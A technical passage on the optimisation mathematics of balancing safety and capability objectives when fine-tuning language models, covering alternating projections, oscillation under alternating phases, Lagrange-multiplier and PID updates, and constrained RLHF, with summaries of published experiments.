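With full projections onto two sets, the cycles minimise the distance between a point in one set and a point in the other. For decades mathematicians looked for a function that the cycles minimise for three or more sets. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti, in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, proved that no such function exists. Their proof assumes that some function $\Phi(a, b, c)$ is smallest exactly at the cycle, whatever three sets we choose, and reaches a contradiction in four steps.

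1. Let the first set contain only the origin and the second only a point $z$ at distance 1 from it. The order of projection goes from the origin to the third set, so the cycle always uses the point of the third set nearest the origin. With $a = 0$ and $b = z$, the function must therefore be smallest at that nearest point, for every choice of the third set.
2. This forces the function to depend almost entirely on the distance of $c$ from the origin. We can spiral from any point to one in another direction that is only slightly closer to the origin, using short segments that each end at their nearest point to the origin. The function cannot increase along the way. It follows that it is constant on every circle around the origin, with at most countably many exceptions.
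3. Now let the second set be the segment from $-z$ to $z$ and the third set the single point $\rho z$, with $\rho > 1$. The cycle uses $z$, so $\Phi(0, z, \rho z) < \Phi(0, -z, \rho z)$. With $-\rho z$ as the third set, the cycle uses $-z$, so $\Phi(0, -z, -\rho z) < \Phi(0, z, -\rho z)$.
4. If $\rho$ is not one of the exceptions, changing the sign of the last point does not change the function. The two inequalities then contradict each other.

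With three or more goals, a trainer therefore can't assume that rotating through full corrections produces the best compromise by some fixed standard. Baillon and colleagues also describe an alternative that keeps a separate copy of the parameters for each set and repeatedly projects the average of the other copies onto that set. If one of the sets is bounded, the average of all the copies approaches a point with the smallest possible sum of squared distances to the sets. For a language model, this would mean training one copy per goal and regularly exchanging weights.

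### A gap can speed up convergence

Alternating projections converge slowly when two discs just touch, and faster when there is a gap between them. For discs of radius 1 with a gap $g$, each cycle multiplies a small error by about $1/(1+g)^2$. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 348 cycles with a gap of 0.01, 37 with a gap of 0.1 and 5 with a gap of 1.

For sets with sharper corners, the method can finish completely. Behling and colleagues proved that it reaches a nearest pair in finitely many cycles if the sets are disjoint, a nearest pair exists and an error bound holds. In its simplest form, the bound concerns the plane that touches the capable set at its nearest points and is perpendicular to the gap. Let $B$ be the set of those nearest points and $H$ the plane. There must be a constant $\omega > 0$ such that every capable $\theta$ near the limit satisfies

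$$\omega \, \operatorname{dist}(\theta, B) \;\le\; \operatorname{dist}(\theta, H).$$

The capable set must therefore rise away from the plane at a steady slope. If this condition holds within a radius $\delta$, one cycle completes convergence once the parameters are within $\min(\omega g, \delta/2)$ of the limit. A larger gap $g$ can widen this region, so the parameters enter it in fewer cycles.

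For example, let the safe set be the half-plane $y \le 0$ and the capable set the wedge $y \ge |x| + g$. From a point $(x, 0)$ with $x > g$, one cycle leads to $((x-g)/2, 0)$. If $x$ is at most $g$, one cycle leads to $(0,0)$, the safe point nearest the capable set. Starting at $x = 10$ gives the following cycle counts.

| Gap | Cycles to reach the nearest pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | infinitely many |
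| 0.1 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |

Bui, Loxton and Moeini (2020), in *A Note on the Finite Convergence of Alternating Projections*, independently found conditions under which alternating projections finish in finitely many cycles, including for nonconvex sets. For a half-space and a set with flat faces, they calculated how large the gap between the two must be, relative to the starting point, for one cycle to be enough.

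In these examples, runs settle into a regular pattern faster when the goals are more incompatible, so a run that settles quickly is not a sign that the goals are compatible.

### How to test for infeasibility

The distance the parameters move at each switch gives a practical test of whether both goals can be met. For two closed convex sets, this distance never increases, because the parameters could return to the point they just left, and the nearest point is no farther away. The distance always tends to the size of the gap between the sets, even if no nearest pair of points exists. In the disc example, it levels off at 1. A limit above zero means that no parameters satisfy both goals, while a limit of zero means that the sets touch, overlap or come arbitrarily close together.

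The same kind of test works for several sets. Borwein and Tam's *The Cyclic Douglas-Rachford Method for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* restates a theorem that, under cyclic projections onto closed convex sets, the parameters either grow without limit or converge to a cycle in which the move at each switch has a fixed length and direction. But we can't tell from the lengths which goals conflict. In the example with three lines, the move between the two safety sets has length 1 even though those sets are compatible.

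A finite run shows only that the distance has not reached zero yet. For two convex sets, though, the change in direction can turn this into proof. Let $m$ be the length of the latest safety correction, and let $\Delta$ be the length of the difference between two unit vectors, one along the preceding task move and one opposite to the correction. If a capable point closest to the safe set lies within distance $R$ of where the task move ended, the angle property of projections gives

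$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; m - R\,\Delta .$$

In the disc example, $R$ cannot exceed 2, the diameter of the capable set. This gives a lower bound on the gap of 0.13 after the first cycle and 0.78 after the second. A trainer should therefore check whether the moves settle in direction as well as in length.

Without such a bound, slow convergence can look just like a gap. For example, two discs of radius 1 might lie above a line, one touching it and the other 0.001 away, with both runs starting at a horizontal distance of 1 from the centre. In the hundredth cycle, the moves onto the discs measure 0.0050 and 0.0055. They differ clearly only much later, reaching 0.0005 and 0.0012 by the thousandth cycle, and few training runs switch phases that many times.

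A local trap is harder to detect because the moves actually stop shrinking. This happened in the earlier example with a safe set in two pieces, even though the goals were compatible. Bui and colleagues explain that for convex sets, two points are a nearest pair exactly when the segment between them is normal to both sets. For nonconvex sets, a nearest pair still has this property, but other pairs can have it too.

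Restarting from different points can help show whether a run has reached the gap. If two runs level off at different distances, the larger distance cannot be the gap. Agreement between runs is only weak evidence that they have reached it, especially if they all start from the same aligned model.

Ordinary training gives another false sign of conflict. A phase with a fixed number of gradient steps moves the parameters even when they are already in the target set, so the distance moved levels off above zero whether or not the goals conflict. The test is meaningful only if each phase stops as soon as its loss meets the threshold. Even then, gradient steps do not find the nearest point in the set, so the distance they cover is only an upper bound on the distance to it.

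It is therefore more useful to record both losses at every switch. If one checkpoint meets both thresholds, the problem is feasible, and a single example is enough to prove it. No number of failed runs of a neural network proves the opposite. (Methods that enforce the thresholds with Lagrange multipliers offer a further warning sign, because multipliers can grow without bound when the goals are incompatible.)

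### A theorem about overlapping prompts

For language models, whether the goals conflict depends partly on the data. In their study of trade-offs, Chen and colleagues analyse a model $\theta$ that minimises $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}$. Their Theorem 2 limits the capability gap $G_{\text{task}}(\theta)$, the amount by which the model's task loss exceeds the lowest value that any model could achieve:

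$$G_{\text{task}}(\theta) \;\le\; \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both}} D_{\text{safe}}(x)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\Vert\,\mu_{\text{task}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The sum covers only prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data. $D_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is the share of the safety data with prompt $x$, and the two $\mu$ terms are the distributions of answers in the two datasets. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If the datasets share no prompts, or if the answers to the shared prompts have the same distribution in both, the right side is zero and safety training does not reduce capability.

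The proof compares the trained model with a patched model, whose answers match the task data on task prompts and the safety data on all other prompts. Since $\theta$ minimises the combined loss, its combined loss is no higher than the patched model's. The patched model has the lowest possible task loss, so the excess task loss of $\theta$ is at most $\lambda$ times the patched model's excess safety loss. That excess safety loss comes only from the shared prompts and equals the sum in the theorem.

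Chen and colleagues assume that the log-probabilities are bounded and that the model can represent each dataset's target distribution. But the proof also requires a single parameter setting that represents the patched model, which matches both datasets at once wherever they don't overlap. When no prompts overlap, this is the same as assuming that some model has the lowest possible loss on both goals. So we can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular network, or a LoRA adapter with few trainable parameters, has the capacity to meet both goals. The theorem also assumes that training finds a global minimum.

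The bound only works in one direction, and it can be far too pessimistic. If the safety data always pair a shared prompt with a refusal and the task data never do, the divergence is infinite, but the actual loss is finite. Suppose both datasets contain only that prompt, and the model complies with probability $p$ and otherwise refuses. The combined loss $-\log p - \lambda \log(1-p)$ is lowest at $p = 1/(1+\lambda)$. The best compromise is therefore to comply half the time when $\lambda = 1$, and one time in ten when $\lambda = 9$.

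This case has an exact test for feasibility. A task loss of at most $\kappa$ requires $p \ge e^{-\kappa}$, and a safety loss of at most $\tau$ requires $1 - p \ge e^{-\tau}$. Both are possible only if

$$e^{-\kappa} + e^{-\tau} \le 1 .$$

Thresholds of 0.7 on both losses are just feasible, but thresholds of 0.5 are not, whatever the number of parameters.

### The overlap experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B. They trained the base model on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, and treated this training as its alignment. They then trained LoRA adapters of rank 16, with about 8.4 million trainable parameters, on a mixture of Orca and either Alpaca, which contains general instructions similar to Orca's, or Commitpackft, which contains requests to modify code, written from GitHub commits. They varied the weight on the alignment loss from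 0.1 to 0.9.

On both datasets, a larger weight preserved more of the original alignment but left a larger capability gap. The gap was smaller for Commitpackft, whose prompts overlap less with Orca's. This fits the prediction that overlap makes the trade-off worse.

The evidence for a conflict with safety is weaker than it looks. The "safety" measure was the loss on Orca, so the experiment did not test whether the models refused harmful requests. The two task datasets also differ in more than their overlap with Orca, and code edits may be easier to learn alongside general instructions. Finally, the theorem concerns prompts that occur in both datasets, whereas Alpaca and Orca have similar kinds of prompts. If few of those prompts are identical, competition for the same parameters would explain the result equally well.

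In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the loss on alignment data with a penalty on the distance from the aligned weights. This kept the alignment loss low, but it left a larger capability gap than training on both datasets did. Keeping the parameters close to the aligned model shrinks the region that training can search, so a problem with a feasible point farther away may have none within reach. (Their Theorem 1 concerns the separate problem of using substitute data to measure safety.)

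### Better optimiser settings recover much of the loss

Some of the training settings that Kim and colleagues tried improved both capability and safety. If the trade-off were fixed, changing a setting such as the learning rate could only improve one by worsening the other. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They measured capability with MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores instruction-following from 1 to 10, and counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrase.

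| Task data | Training | MT-Bench score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | standard settings | 4.46 | 15.96% |
| Dolly | tuned settings | 4.89 | 4.62% |
| Dolly | weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.70% |
| Alpaca | standard settings | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| Alpaca | tuned settings | 4.67 | 8.08% |
| Alpaca | weight averaging | 5.38 | 3.08% |

Weight averaging keeps a moving average of the parameters, starting from the aligned model. None of the runs in the table used safety data. On Dolly, the tuned settings did slightly better than mixing in safety examples, which gave an attack success rate of 4.81% and an MT-Bench score of 4.30.

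Optimiser settings change the path training takes, but not the safe set or the capable set. The tuned Dolly model and the averaged Alpaca model each beat standard fine-tuning on both measures, so better models existed that standard training did not reach. Kim and colleagues attribute this to large steps that carry the parameters out of the safety basin.

The results don't show that the trade-off vanishes. Putting more weight on the earlier parameters in the moving average cut the attack success rate on Dolly to zero, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29. Tuning also left more harm in other models, though it fell from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3-3B. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, the tuned Llama-2 model still failed 48.85% of the time, compared with 57.50% under standard settings. Its score on harmless prompts from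 the same collection fell from 80.48 to 74.76.

Other studies also found no fixed ratio between capability gained and safety lost. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was generally highest at the last checkpoint, after the early rise in harmfulness had usually passed. Of their four models, only the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, became more harmful on average, and Qwen-3-4B became less harmful. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that compliance with harmful requests varied widely even when general capability stayed stable. Some Qwen models complied less often after fine-tuning, although overfitting or a collapse in answer quality may partly explain this.

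### Conflict or interference

These findings are easier to understand if we separate conflict from interference. In a conflict, the task data and the safety data require incompatible answers to the same prompt. Interference occurs between unrelated prompts, when an update that improves the answer to one worsens the answer to another because both answers depend on the same parameters.

Training on one goal can strongly affect another even when some parameters satisfy both. Suppose a linear model with two parameters must output 1 for a task prompt with features $(1, 0)$ and 0 for a safety prompt with features $(1, 0.1)$. Because the features are nearly identical, training on one prompt strongly affects the output for the other. Yet the parameters $(1, -10)$ produce both required outputs. If the features were identical, no parameters could do so, because the model would give both prompts the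 same output.

Restrictions on training can make interference as impossible to resolve as a conflict. If the trainer freezes the second parameter at 0, the task requires the first parameter to be 1 and safety requires it to be 0, so alternating updates move it between 1 and 0 forever. Limiting the parameters to a distance of 5 from the origin also rules out the solution. A LoRA adapter or a strong proximal term could have the same effect on a language model. The remedy would then be a higher rank or a weaker penalty rather than different data.

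Overlap alone doesn't create a conflict, because the answers may agree. Kim and colleagues compared their task datasets with a public safety dataset and found that Orca resembled it most closely. The attack success rate was 0% after fine-tuning on 15,000 Orca examples and only 0.19% after 50,000. However, all the datasets had very low measured similarity to the safety dataset, and the researchers doubt that similarity fully explains the result.

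Evidence also suggests that interference is concentrated in particular parts of a model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) examines how safety training reduces general ability. It ranks attention heads, the units that a language model uses to combine information from different words, by how strongly the gradients of the two goals conflict and how much the model's abilities depend on each head. Most of the loss in ability came from updating a small group of heads, and leaving those heads unchanged during training reduced the loss considerably without making the model less safe. This means that the loss did not come entirely from prompts with incompatible answers.

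Such remedies do not work when the goals genuinely conflict. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a way to recover forgotten abilities by giving the original model a fine-tuned model's output as context. In most of its experiments, the new skill and the old abilities are compatible. One case study instead uses fine-tuned models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. The original model largely followed their harmful answers, and the method did not restore safety. This may be partly because the instructions did not mention safety requirements.

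In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker often makes the two goals incompatible on purpose. An effective safeguard must then leave the loss on the harmful examples high. If the trainer measures capability on the contaminated dataset, successful protection will look like a failure to learn the task. The task threshold should therefore apply only to examples the trainer wants the model to learn, though this requires a way to identify them.

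## Why does alternation oscillate?

Training can keep moving forever when it projects back and forth between sets that don't meet. Ordinary gradient steps can also cycle, because each phase lowers one loss and usually raises the other. Methods that adjust a penalty weight during training also react late, because the weight depends on past violations.

### Cycles from taking turns

Suppose a model has one parameter $x$, the safety loss $x^2/2$ and the task loss $(x-1)^2/2$. Safety training alone would end at 0 and task training alone at 1. With learning rate $\eta$, each gradient step multiplies the distance to the current target by $1-\eta$, so a phase of $K$ steps multiplies it by $r = (1-\eta)^K$. If $s$ is the parameter after a safety phase and $t$ the parameter after a task phase, a repeating cycle requires $s = rt$ and $1 - t = r(1-s)$. The solution is

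$$s = \frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

Each full cycle multiplies the distance to this limit cycle by $r^2$, so training approaches it from any starting point.

| Safety steps | Task steps | $\eta$ | $x$ after safety | $x$ after task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.526 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.259 | 0.741 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.99997 |
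| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.846 | 0.941 |

Longer phases widen the cycle. Its width depends mainly on the product $\eta K$, so ten steps at $\eta = 0.01$ give almost the same cycle as one step at $\eta = 0.1$. With ten steps at $\eta = 0.1$, the safety loss is 0.033 after a safety phase and 0.275 after a task phase, so the measured loss differs about eightfold depending on which phase just ended.

Unequal phases shift the cycle towards the goal that gets more steps. As the learning rate shrinks, the cycle converges to the minimum of a weighted sum of the losses, where each loss is weighted by its number of steps. That minimum is at 0.5 for equal phases and at 0.9 for one safety step to nine task steps, which is Lisa's default ratio. The schedule therefore acts as an implicit penalty weight, and nothing guarantees that the resulting point is safe.

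A cycle can be acceptable if it stays within the feasible range. If both thresholds are 0.15, every value from 0.452 to 0.548 is feasible. The cycle with one step per phase stays inside that interval, but the cycle with ten steps at the same learning rate leaves it.

The same pattern holds for incremental gradient methods, which minimise a sum of functions by taking a step on one function at a time. *Convergence Rate of Incremental Gradient and Newton Methods* (2015) credits Kohonen with showing that, for quadratic functions and a constant step, the iterates may converge to a limit cycle. Bertsekas (2015), in *Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization*, explains why. If $F$ is the sum of the functions, one cycle with step size $\alpha_k$ changes the parameters by

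$$-\alpha_k\big(\nabla F(x_k) + e_k\big).$$

The error $e_k$ arises because earlier steps in a cycle move the point at which later gradients are computed. It is proportional to the step size, so a constant step leaves a permanent oscillation of roughly proportional size. A step that shrinks like $1/k$ removes the oscillation but makes convergence slow. Bertsekas also mentions keeping the step constant and gradually merging the separate steps into one combined gradient. A trainer could do this by alternating at first and computing both gradients together near the end, which would take more memory.

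### When both losses share a minimum

At a point that minimises both losses, both gradients are zero, so neither step moves the parameter. If the task loss in the example were $5x^2/2$, both losses would have their minimum at 0. With $\eta = 0.1$, each safety step would multiply $x$ by 0.9 and each task step would multiply it by 0.5, so alternation would converge quickly at a constant learning rate.

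*A globally convergent incremental Newton method* (2014) proves a result of this kind for a method that also uses second derivatives. With a small enough constant step, the method converges linearly to the optimum under a condition on how fast the individual gradients grow. Without that condition, the theorem guarantees only that the iterates get close to the optimum.

A shared minimum helps only if training can reach it. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen et al., 2024) gives a toy example in which training with long phases swings between the two optima and misses a region that is good for both.

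### Noise and momentum

Language-model training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and the resulting noise can hide the cycle. Suppose every gradient in the first example has an independent random error with standard deviation 1. The parameter then scatters around the cycle with standard deviation $\sqrt{\eta/(2-\eta)}$. This is 0.23 at $\eta = 0.1$, whereas the cycle with one step per phase is 0.05 wide. Dividing the learning rate by ten makes the cycle ten times narrower but reduces the scatter only about threefold. The noise persists even when the two losses share a minimum, unless every training example has a zero gradient there.

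Choosing the goal at random for each step adds noise. *Robust inversion via semistochastic dimensionality reduction* (2011) recounts a bound for random order with a constant step, in which one part of the error shrinks linearly and another stays constant. In the example, tossing a coin for each step scatters the parameter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11, while strict alternation keeps it within 0.03 of that value.

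Momentum can do much more damage. An optimiser with momentum keeps a velocity $v$ and updates

$$v \leftarrow \mu v - \eta \nabla L(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + v .$$

If the trainer doesn't reset $v$ at a switch, the first steps of a safety phase keep moving the parameter in the task phase's direction. With $\mu = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.1$ and five steps per phase, the parameter ends each task phase at 0.63. The first two safety steps then raise it to 0.73 before it starts to fall.

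With ten steps per phase, the parameter swings from −1.40 after the safety phase to 2.40 after the task phase, far outside the interval between the two optima. Under these settings, the parameter naturally oscillates around a fixed target about once every 20 steps, so switching every ten steps reinforces each swing. Resetting the velocity at every switch doesn't help because the phase length is the problem, and the range becomes −1.43 to 2.43.

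Momentum can make training diverge even when both losses share a minimum. Suppose the losses are $x^2/2$ and $5x^2/2$, with the same settings and three steps per phase. Without momentum, each cycle shrinks the error to 9% of its previous size. With momentum, the swings eventually grow by about half each cycle, although training on either loss alone would converge.

Banman, Peet-Pare and colleagues (2022) proved in *Resonance in Weight Space* that such divergence can happen when the inputs shift periodically and one setting of the weights fits all of them. They treat training as an oscillator whose stiffness changes with the data and whose damping is $(1-\mu)/\sqrt{\eta}$, so lowering the momentum $\mu$ or the learning rate $\eta$ adds damping. In a regression with two weights, their theory correctly predicted which settings diverged. They also observed resonance with irregular shifts, neural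 networks and Adam, but only on synthetic data. Adam stores an average of squared gradients as well as a velocity, so the first steps after a switch are also sized for the previous goal.

### A penalty weight that reacts late

Alternation can also take place between the model and a penalty weight. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is a weight on the safety constraint that rises while the model is unsafe and falls while it is safer than necessary. The Lagrangian combines both goals:

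$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\big(L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \tau\big).$$

A primal-dual method alternates between a step on $\theta$ that lowers $\mathcal{L}$ and the multiplier update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda (L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \tau)\}.$$

To see the delay, minimise $(x-1)^2/2$ subject to $x \le 0$. The solution is $x = 0$ with $\lambda = 1$, where the task gradient and the penalty cancel. Let $\alpha$ be the multiplier's learning rate divided by the parameter's. For small steps, training follows

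$$\dot x = 1 - x - \lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha x .$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives the equation of a damped spring:

$$\ddot x + \dot x + \alpha x = 0, \qquad\text{with rates}\qquad \frac{-1 \pm \sqrt{1-4\alpha}}{2}.$$

When $\alpha$ exceeds $1/4$, the number under the root is negative and the parameter oscillates around the solution. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) derives the general form of these rates for one parameter and one equality constraint.

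The table follows a model that starts on the edge of the safe set, at $x = 0$, with $\lambda = 0$.

| $\alpha$ | Largest violation | Deepest swing past 0 into the safe side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | none |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The oscillation occurs because the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as $x$ is positive, so it peaks just as the violation ends. A slow multiplier allows a large and long violation, while a fast one limits the violation but then pushes the model further into the safe set than the constraint requires, which reduces capability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same dilemma for safe reinforcement learning.

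The curvature of the task loss damps the oscillation, so nothing damps it when the task loss is linear. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that updating both variables at the same time then makes them spiral outwards, and only their average over time converges. Sohrabi and colleagues cite a proof that updating one after the other keeps the iterates bounded in such problems. But a guarantee about averages is of little use to a developer who releases the last model from training.

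### When no model meets the constraint

If every model violates the constraint by at least $\delta$, each update raises the multiplier $\lambda$ by at least $\eta_\lambda\delta$, so $\lambda$ grows without bound. For example, suppose the task loss is $(x-1)^2/2$ and the constraint is $x^2/2 + 0.1 \le 0$, which no value of $x$ satisfies. The Lagrangian is lowest at $x = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which moves toward 0 as $\lambda$ grows, so training gradually undoes everything the model learned about the task. The Lagrangian's curvature is $1+\lambda$, so with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient steps start to diverge once $\lambda$ passes 19. If the multiplier's learning rate is also 0.1, $\lambda$ reaches 19 in at most 1,900 steps.

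Dividing the combined gradient by $1+\lambda$ keeps the steps at a normal size, but the updates then become almost pure safety training. Another option is to cap the multiplier, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in a language-model experiment. With a cap of 4, the example would settle at $x = 0.2$, a compromise that still violates the constraint.

A growing multiplier doesn't prove that the goals are incompatible. Sohrabi and colleagues point out that a long period of violation leaves a large multiplier even when a solution exists. The constraint is then enforced too strongly until the multiplier falls.

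### Damping the multiplier

The plain update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added two terms that respond faster. The proportional term depends on the current violation, and the derivative term depends on how quickly the cost is rising. With $\Delta$ for the current violation, $I$ for the running sum of violations and $\partial$ for the latest increase in cost, their multiplier is

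$$\lambda = \max\{0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\}.$$

In the example, a proportional term of strength $\beta$ changes the equation to

$$\ddot x + (1+\beta)\,\dot x + \alpha x = 0 .$$

Oscillation now begins only when $\alpha$ exceeds $(1+\beta)^2/4$. With $\beta = 1$ the limit rises from $1/4$ to 1, and with $\beta = 3$ it rises to 4.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. In most environments, plain multiplier updates made the costs overshoot or oscillate. Adding the proportional term damped most of these oscillations and kept rewards high over a wide range of $K_I$. The derivative term prevented overshoot. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, which the one-parameter example doesn't predict. But the multiplier then jumped between extremes, and the robots earned less reward.

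The extra terms need tuning, as *CSPO* notes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The plain and PID updates are special cases of this controller. It reduced oscillation further, but only in simulated environments.

Momentum, the usual way to speed up training, makes multipliers oscillate more. Sohrabi and colleagues proved that positive momentum corresponds to a negative proportional term, which in the example means less damping. They trained image classifiers that could keep at most 30% of the parameters in each layer. Plain multiplier updates left the layers 5 to 28 percentage points below that limit, and test accuracy was 84.1%. Their controller kept every layer within 2 points of the limit and reached 86.2%.

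Noise limits how strong the proportional term can be. In a fairness task, the term amplified the noise in the measured constraint and made the multipliers unstable, so Sohrabi and colleagues averaged the measurements over time. A trainer who estimates safety from a few prompts would probably have to do the same.

Optimistic updates extrapolate from the last two measurements, replacing the violation $g_t$ with $2g_t - g_{t-1}$. This is the same as adding a proportional term as strong as the integral one. The augmented Lagrangian instead adds a quadratic penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}g^2$ to the model's loss. In the example, this produces the damped equation above, with $c$ in place of $\beta$. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proved that the equivalence holds beyond this example. The two methods produce the same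 sequence of model parameters for equality constraints, given suitable starting values, and have the same stable solutions for inequality constraints. Both can reach local solutions of nonconvex problems that the plain method cannot. However, too much damping makes the problem badly conditioned and can slow convergence.

The equivalence assumes one model step per multiplier update, so it doesn't cover long phases. After the first step of a phase, the model minimises the ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed weight, and the guarantees no longer apply. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the augmented Lagrangian for such schedules. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the augmented Lagrangian, with a separate multiplier for each state, because the quadratic penalty takes effect immediately while the multipliers are still adjusting.

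### Constrained alignment of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score well on a reward model, which developers fit to human preferences. Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. It maximises the average helpfulness score and uses a multiplier to keep the average harm score below a limit. Li and colleagues classify it as a primal-dual method that updates the model a few times for each multiplier update, and note that such methods have no guarantee for the final model that training produces.

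One proposal is to use optimistic updates for both the model and the multiplier. If training could adjust the probability of every answer directly, the last iterate would converge linearly to the best safe policy. For a real network, convergence is guaranteed only to a neighbourhood of that policy, whose size depends on approximation errors. The convergence result also assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin, so it doesn't cover incompatible goals.

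In a test with two possible answers, the plain method kept oscillating and the optimistic one converged. Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 prompts from the Safe RLHF data. The optimistic method ended within the safety limit, and the plain method ended with worse safety. But they deliberately chose large steps that destabilise the plain method, so the result doesn't show that well-tuned Safe RLHF oscillates. The experiment also used optimism only for the multiplier, and the same scoring models guided training and judged the results.

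*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a run with less oscillation. The multiplier rose while the harm score was above the limit and fell once the score dropped below it. The run lasted only 20 steps and began from a model already trained with a fixed weight of 2, so it was unlikely to reveal a slow oscillation.

Some methods avoid the alternation altogether. For a fixed multiplier, the best policy has a formula, in which $r$ is the helpfulness score, $c$ the harm score and $b$ the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model:

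$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big((r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y))/b\big).$$

Only $\lambda$ is then unknown, and finding it is a one-dimensional convex problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) solves that problem and reweights its answers as the model responds to a prompt, without further training. Other methods train a network to match the formula, but the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, as Li and colleagues note.

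### Fixed penalties and projection

A fixed penalty weight cannot lag, but it has to be right from the start, as the earlier table of penalty weights showed. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a network that had to lose half its parameters, and finding a good weight for it took seven full training runs. For some nonconvex problems, no fixed weight works. If the task loss is $\cos x$ and the constraint is $\sin x \le 0.5$ on the interval from 0 to $\pi/2$, every weight below 1 gives $\pi/2$, which violates the constraint, and every weight above 1 gives 0, the worst point for the task. A multiplier with enough proportional control finds the true solution, $\pi/6$.

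In practice, simple penalties sometimes work better than Lagrange multipliers. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) cites work on image networks in which they did, and with much less computation.

A fixed-weight penalty can enforce a limit if it applies only to violations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the penalty $\lambda\max\{0, J_C\}$, where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average harm score exceeds its limit. A safe policy has no penalty, so the best penalised policy's penalty is at most the extra reward it gains, which is at most $R_{\max}$. Its violation is therefore at most $R_{\max}/\lambda$ if a safe policy exists and training finds the optimum. Keeping the violation below a small $\varepsilon$ requires a weight of $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, but the method uses a moderate weight in practice, so the guarantee is weaker. The gradient also changes suddenly at the limit, which brings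 back the oscillation caused by alternating updates. In the example with $x \le 0$, a weight of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1 leave the parameter jumping between about −0.05 and 0.05.

Projection has no memory either. As in the earlier runs of projected gradient descent, the model is safe after every correction, but the task steps keep undoing the corrections. Once a multiplier has settled at 1, it cancels the task gradient exactly and the parameter stays at 0, but with $\alpha = 1$ it allows a violation of 0.55 before settling. Ramirez and colleagues note that deep networks often lack the structure needed for exact projection, so the choice there is between a multiplier that must first settle and an approximate projection.

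## What happened when language models were trained in alternating phases?

In experiments, language models had the same problem as the one-parameter examples. After a long phase, the model was biased towards whichever goal it was trained on last. Switching goals at every step largely removes this bias, and a penalty on distance from the previous checkpoint makes long phases safer. But a single short correction after training can also restore refusals, so some models may not need repeated alternation.

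### One long phase for each goal

Fernando and colleagues studied two common stages in training a chat model. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a given answer to each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the one people preferred relative to the other. Developers usually finish one stage before starting the next.

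The theory uses a simplified model in which every prompt $x$ and answer $y$ has a fixed list of features $\phi_{y,x}$, and

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top \phi_{y,x})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\theta^\top \phi_{y',x})} .$$

This softmax formula is exact for a language model if training changes only its output layer. Both losses are then convex, so neither has suboptimal local minima.

The first theorem concerns one preference phase followed by one equally long fine-tuning phase. For some datasets, the weighted sum $\lambda L_{\text{pref}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{sft}}$ stays at least a fixed amount above its minimum, however long the phases last. The proof uses one parameter and one example per dataset, which give the losses

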